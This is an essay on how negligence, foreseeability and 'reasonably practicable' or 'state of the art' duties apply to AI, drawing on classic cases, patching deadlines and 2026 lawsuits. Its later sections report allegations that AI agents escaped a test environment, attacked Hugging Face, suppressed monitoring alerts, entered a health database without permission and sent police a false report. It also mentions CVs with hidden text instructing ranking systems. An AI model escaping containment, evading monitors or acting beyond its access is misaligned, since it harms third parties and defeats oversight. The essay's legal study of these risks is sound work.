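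Giving doctors a good AI system does not always improve their performance. In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, and those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on average against 74% for the others. GPT-4 working alone scored much higher than both groups. Current models are far better, but a hospital still has to find out how well its own staff work with them. Polish researchers reported in 2025 that after four endoscopy centres introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28% before. The study could not rule out other causes. If AI does weaken doctors' unaided skills, the harm on days when the software is unavailable belongs on the cost side of the formula.

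A technology can also become compulsory because doctors fear lawsuits, as in Gibson's example of the ultrasound. This happened with X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated in 1895. By 1897 American courts were accepting X-ray pictures as evidence, although many doctors thought X-rays were more of a toy than a medical tool. Hurwitz and Lu describe how surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits. X-rays then became ordinary practice, and AI may become ordinary practice in the same way, well before a judge requires it.

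A federal court has declined to require AI for document review in litigation, a task often cited as proof that courts will require AI once it outperforms people. In a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack, software-assisted review found 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for people reading everything, and far fewer of the documents it selected were irrelevant. But in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), magistrate judge Andrew Peck refused to make the city use such software, although he had been the first American judge to approve it and thought it the best tool for most cases. He wrote, "We are not there yet," but accepted that it might one day be unreasonable to refuse to use it.

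The software had outperformed people for at least five years, yet even the judge most sympathetic to it would not require its use. The Australian courts that came to expect its use said so in practice notes. These rulings concern how parties to a lawsuit should produce documents, and a court may be less patient when a delay in adopting better software injures people.

On this evidence, failing to use AI will become negligent at different times for different uses. This will probably happen first where a tool has done well in trials on similar patients, costs little and leaves the final decision to a professional. The duty should apply to hospitals before individual doctors, for much the same reason that the tugs' owner was held liable for the missing radios.

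### How quickly to install a security update

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first restricted it to selected organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic reported that the model could turn a published fix into a working attack without human help. Attackers can use any security update as a clue to the flaw it repairs, so the days between its release and installation have become more dangerous. There are also more updates to install, because monthly disclosures of flaws doubled during the year.

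Hand's formula can show how this changes a reasonable deadline. Suppose a breach would cost a company $4 million, and each unfixed critical flaw carries a one in 10,000 chance of a breach per day. Each day a flaw stays unfixed then costs $400 on average. With 12 critical flaws a year, fixing them within seven days instead of 30 saves about $110,000. If the extra staff and testing cost $150,000, the company can reasonably keep its monthly schedule.

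When the number of flaws doubles to 24, fixing them within a week saves about $221,000. The company now has to do so, even if the heavier workload raises the cost to $200,000. Going from seven days to one would save only another $58,000, so the company would not have to do it if it cost a further $150,000. But if faster attackers also tripled the daily chance of a breach, that step would save about $173,000, and the company would have to take it.

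These calculations assume that every day of delay is equally dangerous. If most attacks come in the first two days, a company that cuts its delay from 30 days to seven gets little protection for its money. It would do better to switch off the vulnerable feature until it can install the update.

Installing updates quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. A hospital that delays an update for a day to test it on a few machines may be acting more carefully than one that installs it everywhere at once. As AI makes this testing cheaper and faster, hospitals have less excuse for delay.

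Before Mythos, public authorities had given several different deadlines for fixing security flaws. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, generally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly identified flaws that attackers were already using. Australia's cybersecurity authority recommended 48 hours for critical flaws in internet-facing services. Neither figure binds an ordinary private company, but a claimant can use both to show how quickly flaws can be fixed.

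Regulators with power over private companies have been less exact. In January 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned companies to take reasonable steps to fix a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, or face legal action, but it set no deadline in days. Orders this general are legally risky, since an appeals court had already struck down one FTC security order as too vague. The UK's Information Commissioner was more specific in 2022, when he fined the law firm Tuckers £98,000 after a ransomware attack. Tuckers had taken five months to install a critical update, and he compared this with the 14 days allowed by Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme.

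A company's own deadline can also count against it. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax told its staff to fix a critical flaw within 48 hours but did not check that they had done so, and attackers stole data about some 147 million people. The FTC's complaint cited the 48-hour order and the failure to check on it, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. A security manager therefore has reason to avoid writing "all critical updates within 24 hours" into a policy if the company cannot meet that deadline.

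A law firm that tells its clients to install every critical update within a day is predicting what a court or regulator will decide. The prediction may be sensible, and a claimant could use widely read advice like this to show that companies knew of the danger, but it does not set a legal deadline. A company that takes five days because it tests each update first, but shields its exposed systems in the meantime, has a much better defence than the online pharmacy, which updates monthly.

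### Comparing an AI with people and other AIs

When an AI system doing the work itself causes an injury, a court needs something to compare it with. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that a reasonable human is too low a bar, because AI can and should do better at many tasks. Comparing an AI system only with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few of them. He proposes comparing it with all the people and AI systems that do the same work. An AI system would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for that group.

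The combined rate is an average weighted by how much of the work each group does. If people cause 10 harms per million tasks, AI systems cause 4, and AI does a share *s* of the work, the limit is:

10 × (1 − *s*) + 4 × *s* = 10 − 6*s*

When AI does 10% of the work, the limit is 9.4 harms per million tasks, and a system that causes 6 passes easily. The limit falls to 6 when AI does two thirds of the work and to 5.2 when it does 80%, at which point the same system, unchanged, fails. The limit falls because AI systems take over more of the work, even if none of them improves.

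Diamantis argues that this test would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. That depends on whose work a new system takes over. When AI does 80% of the work, a system that causes 6 harms per million tasks prevents 4 harms for every million tasks it takes over from people. The test would still discourage its release, because 6 is above the average of 5.2. If the system took over work from people and AI systems in proportion to their shares, it would add 0.8 harms per million tasks, and discouraging its release would be right.

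Measuring harm rates also requires a lot of data. After 37.5 million tasks, a system with a true rate of 6 harms per million tasks would have caused about 225 harms, while a limit of 5.2 per million would allow 195. Chance would typically move such a count by about 15 either way, so a court would need about that many tasks to be fairly confident that the system was over the limit. A widely used chatbot might complete that many within days, but a surgical robot might never do so. The tasks must also be comparable, since a self-driving car that stays on dry motorways should have fewer accidents than people who drive on icy lanes.

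A rate does not show whether a particular injury was easy to prevent. Suppose a system causes only 3 harms per million tasks but has a known fault that its maker could repair for $1,000. The system easily passes Diamantis's test, but under Hand's formula the maker is negligent if the fault is likely to cause more than $1,000 of harm. The combined rate therefore works better as a minimum for AI systems than as a complete account of reasonable care. Diamantis proposes it only for AI. It would be a strange rule for people, because the average person would fail it as soon as AI did any of the work.

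### Technical standards as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu found 107 American cases that discussed industry standards in a relevant way. Complying with a standard was almost never enough for a defendant to win, though companies often hope it will protect them from lawsuits. Defendants also rarely lost just because they had breached one. The sample came from keyword searches and is too small for statistical conclusions, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from their case summaries and outline. Still, the finding fits *Hooper*, since a published standard is often a trade's custom written down.

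An engineering standard's use as evidence depends on its date and on what a party wants to prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court let an injured person use a standard published after the machine was made to show that a safer design had been feasible. Someone injured by an AI system in 2024 could therefore use a 2026 testing standard as evidence that better tests were possible, but would need other evidence that developers knew about them.

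The standard must also apply to the person it is used against. An Ohio court would not let a toolmaker use a standard on the safe use of hammers against an injured customer, because jurors might have thought the law required the customer to follow it. A similar problem could arise if an AI developer blamed a user for ignoring guidance written for companies. In Pennsylvania, manufacturers cannot use compliance with standards to defend a design in a strict liability case. The courts there reason that strict liability concerns the product, and that such evidence draws attention to how careful the manufacturer was.

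Legislatures can give standards more force. Under a Michigan statute, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, but the injured person can try to prove otherwise. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, providers that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but this presumption does not extend to negligence claims.

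Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to carry less weight in court than older ones, at least for now. A long-established ladder standard reflects decades of accidents, whereas committees are writing AI standards before they have much experience to draw on. Many AI standards also describe how a company should manage risk but don't specify how safe its product must be. A developer that follows the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, can show a jury how it looked for dangers, but the jury can still ask why it left out a cheap filter that its competitors had already installed.

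## Working out what was foreseeable

A jury can blame a developer for leaving out a cheap filter only if the developer should have realised that somebody might get hurt without it. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Negligence law uses this test to decide whether the defendant broke a duty and to limit which harms a careless defendant must pay for.

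### Fireworks on a railway platform

In August 1924 Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train on a platform in Brooklyn. Two railway guards helped a man onto another train as it moved off, and knocked a parcel out of his arms. The parcel was wrapped in newspaper, so nobody could see that it held fireworks. They exploded on the rails, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000.

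New York's highest court overturned the award by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Chief Judge Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." The guards may have been careless with the man's parcel, but nothing about a parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested danger to a woman standing many feet away, so the railway had broken no duty to her. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. He would have let courts decide where liability ends by a rough sense of justice, with foreseeability as one of several considerations.

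Their disagreement still matters in American courts because judges decide whether a duty exists, while juries usually decide how far liability for a breach extends. An AI company that persuades a judge to follow Cardozo may get a claim dismissed before any jury hears it.

### One fire, two results

In October 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, and decided it was safe to carry on. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire and damaged the wharf and two ships.

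The wharf's owner sued first. The trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from New South Wales, held that a careless defendant pays only for kinds of damage that were foreseeable. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf but not that it would set the wharf alight, so the claim for the fire failed.

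The ships' owners sued over the same fire and won in 1966. On their evidence, the judge found that a reasonable engineer would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid held that this was enough. A careful person may ignore a tiny risk for a good reason, such as the cost of removing it, but stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

The two cases had different outcomes largely because the wharf's owner had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's crew should have foreseen it, so should its own men welding above the oil, and in New South Wales at the time a claimant's own carelessness defeated the whole claim. Two courts could likewise reach opposite findings about the same AI incident if one claimant obtains the developer's internal test results and the other relies on news reports.

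### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an unforeseeable explosion, and he fell in and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.

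A year later the Court of Appeal was less generous to the claimant in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two afterwards the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted, burning a man nearby. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so the man lost. Lawyers find the two decisions hard to reconcile, since both claimants were burned by an obvious source of heat.

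How the harm is described can decide a case about AI, because each particular sequence of events may be very unlikely even when harm of that general kind is not. Suppose an AI agent under test has 200 independent routes out of its test environment, each with a one in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The developer's lawyer will describe the specific route the agent took, while the injured person's lawyer will describe the event more generally as an escape.

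One sensible way to decide how specifically the developer had to foresee what happened is to ask what the missing precaution was meant to prevent. If better isolation would have blocked nearly all the escape routes, the developer needed to foresee only that the agent might escape. If the agent did harm that isolation was never meant to prevent, such as giving a researcher dangerous medical advice during the test, the risk of an escape does not make that harm foreseeable.

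### Reports that make a harm foreseeable

AI widens the range of foreseeable harm in two ways. First, more capable systems do more kinds of damage, and researchers and journalists publish accounts of it. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI companies on 12 November. The complaint draws on several such accounts. According to press reports from September and October, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database without permission, and an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report.

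As with the reported breach in Spain, other developers can no longer call such conduct unheard of, even if their own agents have never done it. An evaluation published before a model's release can have the same effect by showing that the model can do something before it has done it to anyone.

Whether a defendant should have read the report depends on who the defendant is. A court would expect a company that trains frontier models to follow other companies' evaluations, but it would not expect that of a florist who uses a chatbot to answer customers. Good evaluations can also make harm less foreseeable. If several independent teams try hard to make a model carry out a certain attack and fail, a firm that relies on their work has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the attack if it later happens.

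### When a company reads a threat

The second way is better detection. A company whose software reads conversations or monitors its own agents may see danger while there is still time to act. But under the general American rule, knowing that someone is in danger does not create a duty to help, unless there is a special relationship with the victim or with the person causing the danger.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the leading case on such a relationship. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

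The California Supreme Court held that once a therapist decides, or by the standards of the profession should have decided, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may include warning the victim or telling the police. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable person to warn.

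Whether an AI company is enough like a therapist is an open question. Many people confide in chatbots, and the company can suspend an account, but it has not agreed to treat anyone and may know little about who the user is. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That suit may test the point, though a Canadian court can consider *Tarasoff* but does not have to follow it.

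False alarms are the main practical argument against a broad duty. If 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, a detector that spots 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and reporting them all would swamp the police and expose private conversations. A better detector that still spotted 90 but wrongly flagged only one in ten million other users would raise about ten false alarms. It would then look reasonable to require that someone read the flagged conversations and report a serious threat against an identifiable person.

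A duty that depended only on actual knowledge would encourage companies not to look. The words "should have decided" reduce that temptation because they let a court judge a therapist partly by what a competent colleague would have noticed. AI companies have no settled professional standard yet for reading users' conversations, so a court would have to work out what a careful company would have noticed.

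### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable harm before anyone is injured. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must estimate and address the risks of both normal use and such misuse. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to mention foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

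The Act classes systems that rank job applicants as high-risk. A manager might use such a system's rankings to decide which existing employees to dismiss. Applicants might send CVs that other AI systems have written to score well, perhaps with hidden text telling the ranking system to put them first. All of this is foreseeable in 2026, even though the provider didn't intend it. The provider does not have to plan for every imaginable abuse, such as someone using the software to choose a jury.

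The list of foreseeable misuses grows after release. Article 9 describes risk management as continuous throughout a system's life, and requires the provider to consider what it learns from monitoring the system in use. A provider that keeps receiving CVs with hidden instructions therefore cannot rely on a risk assessment made before anyone had tried this. The duty goes further than ordinary negligence law, because a provider can breach it even if nobody is hurt.

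The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A European frontier AI developer whose experimental agents got out of a laboratory could therefore argue that Article 9 did not yet apply, though people the agents harmed could still sue for negligence.

### California's suit over Hugging Face

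In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents that lasted about two and a half days, and calls it "entirely foreseeable".

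The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

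Neither claim is for negligence, so the state does not have to prove foreseeability as Palsgraf had to. But what OpenAI knew matters to both. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The Unfair Competition Law claim rests partly on the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public of safeguards it knew were inadequate.

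The California Attorney General gives several reasons for calling the attack foreseeable, all of which are allegations that no court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and carry out attacks on their own, and that they sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and tested them.
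- The test environment was "flawed and exploitable", and oversight was poor.
- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- The company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The most important allegation is that there were signs of earlier escapes. If they existed, the state does not need to rely on general predictions about AI, because the same kind of event had already begun. It also matters whether OpenAI ignored the signs, which would mean it knew of the danger, or missed them, in which case it may be at fault only if a careful company would have noticed. In an earlier suit, a public interest law nonprofit made the more serious allegation, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit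 Says*.

Some of the state's other evidence is weaker on foreseeability. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before the July attack can show that the attack was foreseeable. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a November research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both months after the attack, though they may help persuade a judge that the danger continues and calls for an order.

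OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office.

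If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, that is evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen it too. The reply works better as a defence of OpenAI's precautions, because if no laboratory knew how to contain such agents reliably, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. Under *Hooper*, though, a whole industry can be careless, and a laboratory that could not contain an agent could still have delayed the test or cut off its internet access. The later improvements do not show that OpenAI was careful in July, and under a California evidence rule much like Rule 407, the state normally could not use them to prove carelessness either.

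### Florida's negligence claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, and its claims include negligence. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Altman failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it adequately or warn of its risks, and that the "foreseeable result" was emotional harm, violence and death. A separate claim of gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, alleges that they consciously disregarded the danger. The state says that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' concerns and that Altman personally pushed through the release of one model without enough safety review.

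| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged harm | Agents attacked other organisations' computers during testing | ChatGPT contributed to suicide, violence, addiction and other harm |
| Main claims | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Negligence, gross negligence, product liability, public nuisance, deceptive practices and others |
| Alleged knowledge | Dangerous models, weak containment, signs of earlier escapes | Internal warnings; general awareness of great danger |
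| Role of foreseeability | Supports the claims about knowledge and unreasonable conduct | Needed to prove carelessness and again for each kind of harm |

Florida's task is harder in one respect, because a person, rather than the product, directly caused much of the harm. The most prominent incident in its suit is the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270 messages, according to court documents. A defendant can still be liable when someone else commits the crime, especially if the precaution it failed to take was meant to prevent such crimes. But Florida will have to show that OpenAI should have anticipated this kind of violence before April 2025, and that a safer design would probably have prevented it.

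The state also cites OpenAI's awareness that its technology might cause human extinction, but this helps very little with the negligence claims. In the first *Wagon Mound* decision, the defendant could foresee that spilled oil would foul a wharf, but it was not liable for the resulting fire because the fire was not foreseeable. Similarly, a fear of extinction does not make a teenager's addiction to a chatbot foreseeable. An internal memo about addiction would be far better evidence.

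### Do warnings count against the people who give them?

Florida's use of that warning, and California's use of OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks, suggest an objection to the whole test. If lawyers can use a company's honest statements about danger to prove that harm was foreseeable, the company may do better to say nothing. The nonprofits' suit is a more extreme example. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants ask the court to stop the companies, while crediting them with having been "frank". They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

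One reply is that silence would not help a developer much, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have known. A developer that publishes nothing is still judged against what its competitors publish, and its internal test results can come out in court. Companies also cannot always stay silent, because American law requires them to disclose material risks in documents for selling shares. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning in one such document that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

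Knowing about a danger does not by itself make a company liable. A company that finds a flaw, tells people and fixes it has a stronger defence than one that never looked, and publishing the warning may defeat a claim that it failed to warn. A company's own statements weaken its defence most when it warned of a specific danger and then did nothing about it.

These replies are good enough for speeches and general forecasts, which prove little about any particular accident, but they are less convincing for voluntary tests. Suppose one laboratory spends $2 million on an unusual test and finds that its agents sometimes delete customers' backups, while a competitor whose agents have the same fault never runs the test. Both release their agents, and both cause damage. The first company is easier to sue because its test results show that it knew about the fault. Anyone suing the second has to prove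 that a careful laboratory would have run the test, which is difficult if hardly anyone did.

Legislators could reduce this unfairness by protecting safety reports but not the conduct they describe. American aviation has such a scheme. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. An equivalent for AI could stop claimants from using a safety report made promptly as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It should not cover a company that reports a danger and carries on as before, or reporting would become an easy way to avoid liability.

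### Systems that nobody can predict

Another objection is that foreseeability cannot work for systems that surprise their own developers. Every harm seems foreseeable if a company knows that its agents may do almost anything, but none is if foreseeability means predicting what an agent will actually do. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns of the first result, since jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

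The law has dealt with unpredictable things before. Someone who leaves a farm gate open near a road can foresee that the cattle might collide with a car, even without knowing which way they will go or which car they will hit. California makes a similar argument about OpenAI. It alleges that the company knew its models "do not behave predictably", and on that argument their unpredictability was a reason for stronger containment.

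An agent's access limits the harm that its developer should foresee. An agent that can only read and edit a company's calendar may cancel the wrong meeting, but it cannot empty a bank account. If the company gives the same agent a payment card and internet access, unauthorised purchases and attacks on other computers become foreseeable, provided that evaluations show it is capable of them. A developer can list the foreseeable harms before a test, based on the agent's tools, permissions and measured abilities, without predicting any particular action. The list will be incomplete if the agent can get past its restrictions, so the developer must also assess how reliable they are.

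A very capable agent with wide access may make many harms foreseeable, but the developer is not automatically liable for all of them. The injured person still has to show that the developer failed to take a precaution that was reasonable given its cost, and that this precaution would have prevented the harm. The flood experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski suggests that jurors who know how badly things turned out may neglect these questions, so dated records help a developer here too.

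When a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and an agent still does damage, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Foreseeability cannot solve this problem. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

American law already makes people who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, pay for the physical harm it causes even if they were careful. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Tests of frontier agents with weakened safeguards might qualify, but ordinary office use of agents is probably too common, and a break-in that only exposes data may not count as physical harm. The risk must also be foreseeable, so a court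 would still have to ask what the developer could have known when it started the test.

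## Working out what "state of the art" and "reasonably practicable" require

Negligence law usually applies after someone has been hurt. Safety statutes also apply beforehand, and many require whatever is "reasonably practicable" or in line with the "state of the art". A firm works out what is reasonably practicable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it would remove. The state of the art depends on how far technology has advanced, and cost is considered separately or not at all.

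### A precaution can cost more than it saves

The British test comes from a case about a miner called Edwards, who died when part of an underground road collapsed. That section had no timber supports, although others did, and the National Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk, according to NEBOSH Revision's *Case Law* (2011), a study blog. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

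In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that deciding what is reasonably practicable means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not proved one.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also uses "reasonably practicable" for most of the general duties that British employers owe to workers and the public. An employer accused of breaching one of these duties must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. SHP, a safety magazine, notes that *Edwards* was a compensation claim, not a prosecution, and predates the Act. But the House of Lords took a similar approach to the Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), where Lord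 Jauncey weighed the likelihood of an accident against the cost of preventing it.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still relies on *Edwards*. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its staff on keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), says employers must take a precaution even if it costs more than the harm it would prevent, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

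UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry document that summarises HSE's views, turns this into a formula. A precaution is not worth taking if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and HSE has no formula for it. As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors use disproportion factors from a 1987 inquiry into a planned reactor: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

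In an imaginary warehouse, forklift trucks kill one worker every hundred years on average. An AI camera system that stops a truck when someone steps in front of it would prevent 80% of these deaths, or 0.008 deaths a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The benefit is 0.008 × £2,264,000, or about £18,100 a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the warehouse must buy the system unless it costs more than about £54,300 a year.

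| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the system | £90,000 | £40,000 |
| Yearly benefit | £18,100 | £18,100 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Must the warehouse buy it? | No | Yes |

The Learned Hand test would not require the warehouse to have the system in either year, because even £40,000 is more than the £18,100 the system saves. The British test requires the system earlier, while it still costs more than twice what it saves.

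The table leaves out non-fatal injuries. If the system also prevents one serious injury every two years, at HSE's value of £45,600 each, the benefit rises to about £40,900 a year. The warehouse should then have bought the system in 2024, even at £90,000. HSE advises employers to check how far the result depends on such assumptions, particularly when they use it to argue against a precaution. HSE also subtracts non-safety savings from the cost. This could matter a great deal for AI, since a camera system that also prevents damage to stock may cost very little overall.

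HSE accepts that the best controls on the market may cost too much, that employers may not have to bring older equipment up to modern standards, and that they can relax a control if a risk turns out to be smaller than people thought. Its guidance also says inspectors should not enforce a precaution just because a few employers have adopted it. This approach is more cautious than the ruling on the tugs' radios in *Hooper*, though HSE's guidance does not bind courts.

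### The ladder from the Kalkar case

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology", and an administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act and described three ways in which a law can refer to technology:

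- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** Authorities only have to find out what most practitioners think. The drawback is that majority opinion lags behind new developments.
- **State of the art.** A measure can count before practitioners generally recognise it or have confirmed it in practice. This keeps the law closer to current technology but makes the facts harder for authorities and courts to establish.
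- **State of science and technology.** The latest scientific knowledge counts too. The Atomic Energy Act used this level.

The highest standard can require technology that nobody can yet build. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, explains that it includes the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not the technology is feasible or available. If science shows that a reactor needs a certain safeguard and engineers cannot yet make it, the authorities must refuse the licence. The development-risk defence in product liability belongs at this level too, because it also refers to scientific and technical knowledge.

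The Court accepted such an open reference for two main reasons. First, it held that fixing a standard in rigid rules "would be regression at the expense of safety", because the rules would stay the same while knowledge of the dangers grew. Second, parliament had already made the fundamental decision to use nuclear energy, which only it could make, and the executive was better equipped to assess the risks of each plant and keep adjusting the precautions.

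The Court admitted that this left authorities and courts to fill a gap in the legislation, and that some legal uncertainty had to be accepted as a result. It also allowed some risk to remain, since the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still for more serious kinds of harm, but did not have to be zero. Nuklearia's *Deutschland darf Kernenergie nicht willkürlich verbieten* (2018), a leaflet by a pro-nuclear group, quotes the judges as writing that a demand for absolute safety would rule out almost any state approval of technology.

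This reasoning suits a system in which an authority examines each plant before it operates. The operator learns what the open phrase requires from the conditions of its licence, and can challenge those conditions in court. The EU AI Act creates no such authority for general-purpose models, so a developer must first decide for itself what the phrase requires, and may learn that it was wrong only after release.

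### What "best available" duties achieved in the United States

For decades, American air pollution law has included duties tied to the best technology in use. Until 1990, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollutants to levels that would protect health with an ample margin of safety. Disputes about what was safe delayed the agency, and it regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years.

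In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and changed the test. In most industries, existing plants must now at least match the average of the cleanest 12% of similar plants, and new plants must at least match the cleanest one. The EPA later issued rules for 174 kinds of industrial source, which it estimated would cut toxic emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner defends rules like these in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000) because regulators can write them without first settling every scientific dispute and can enforce them easily.

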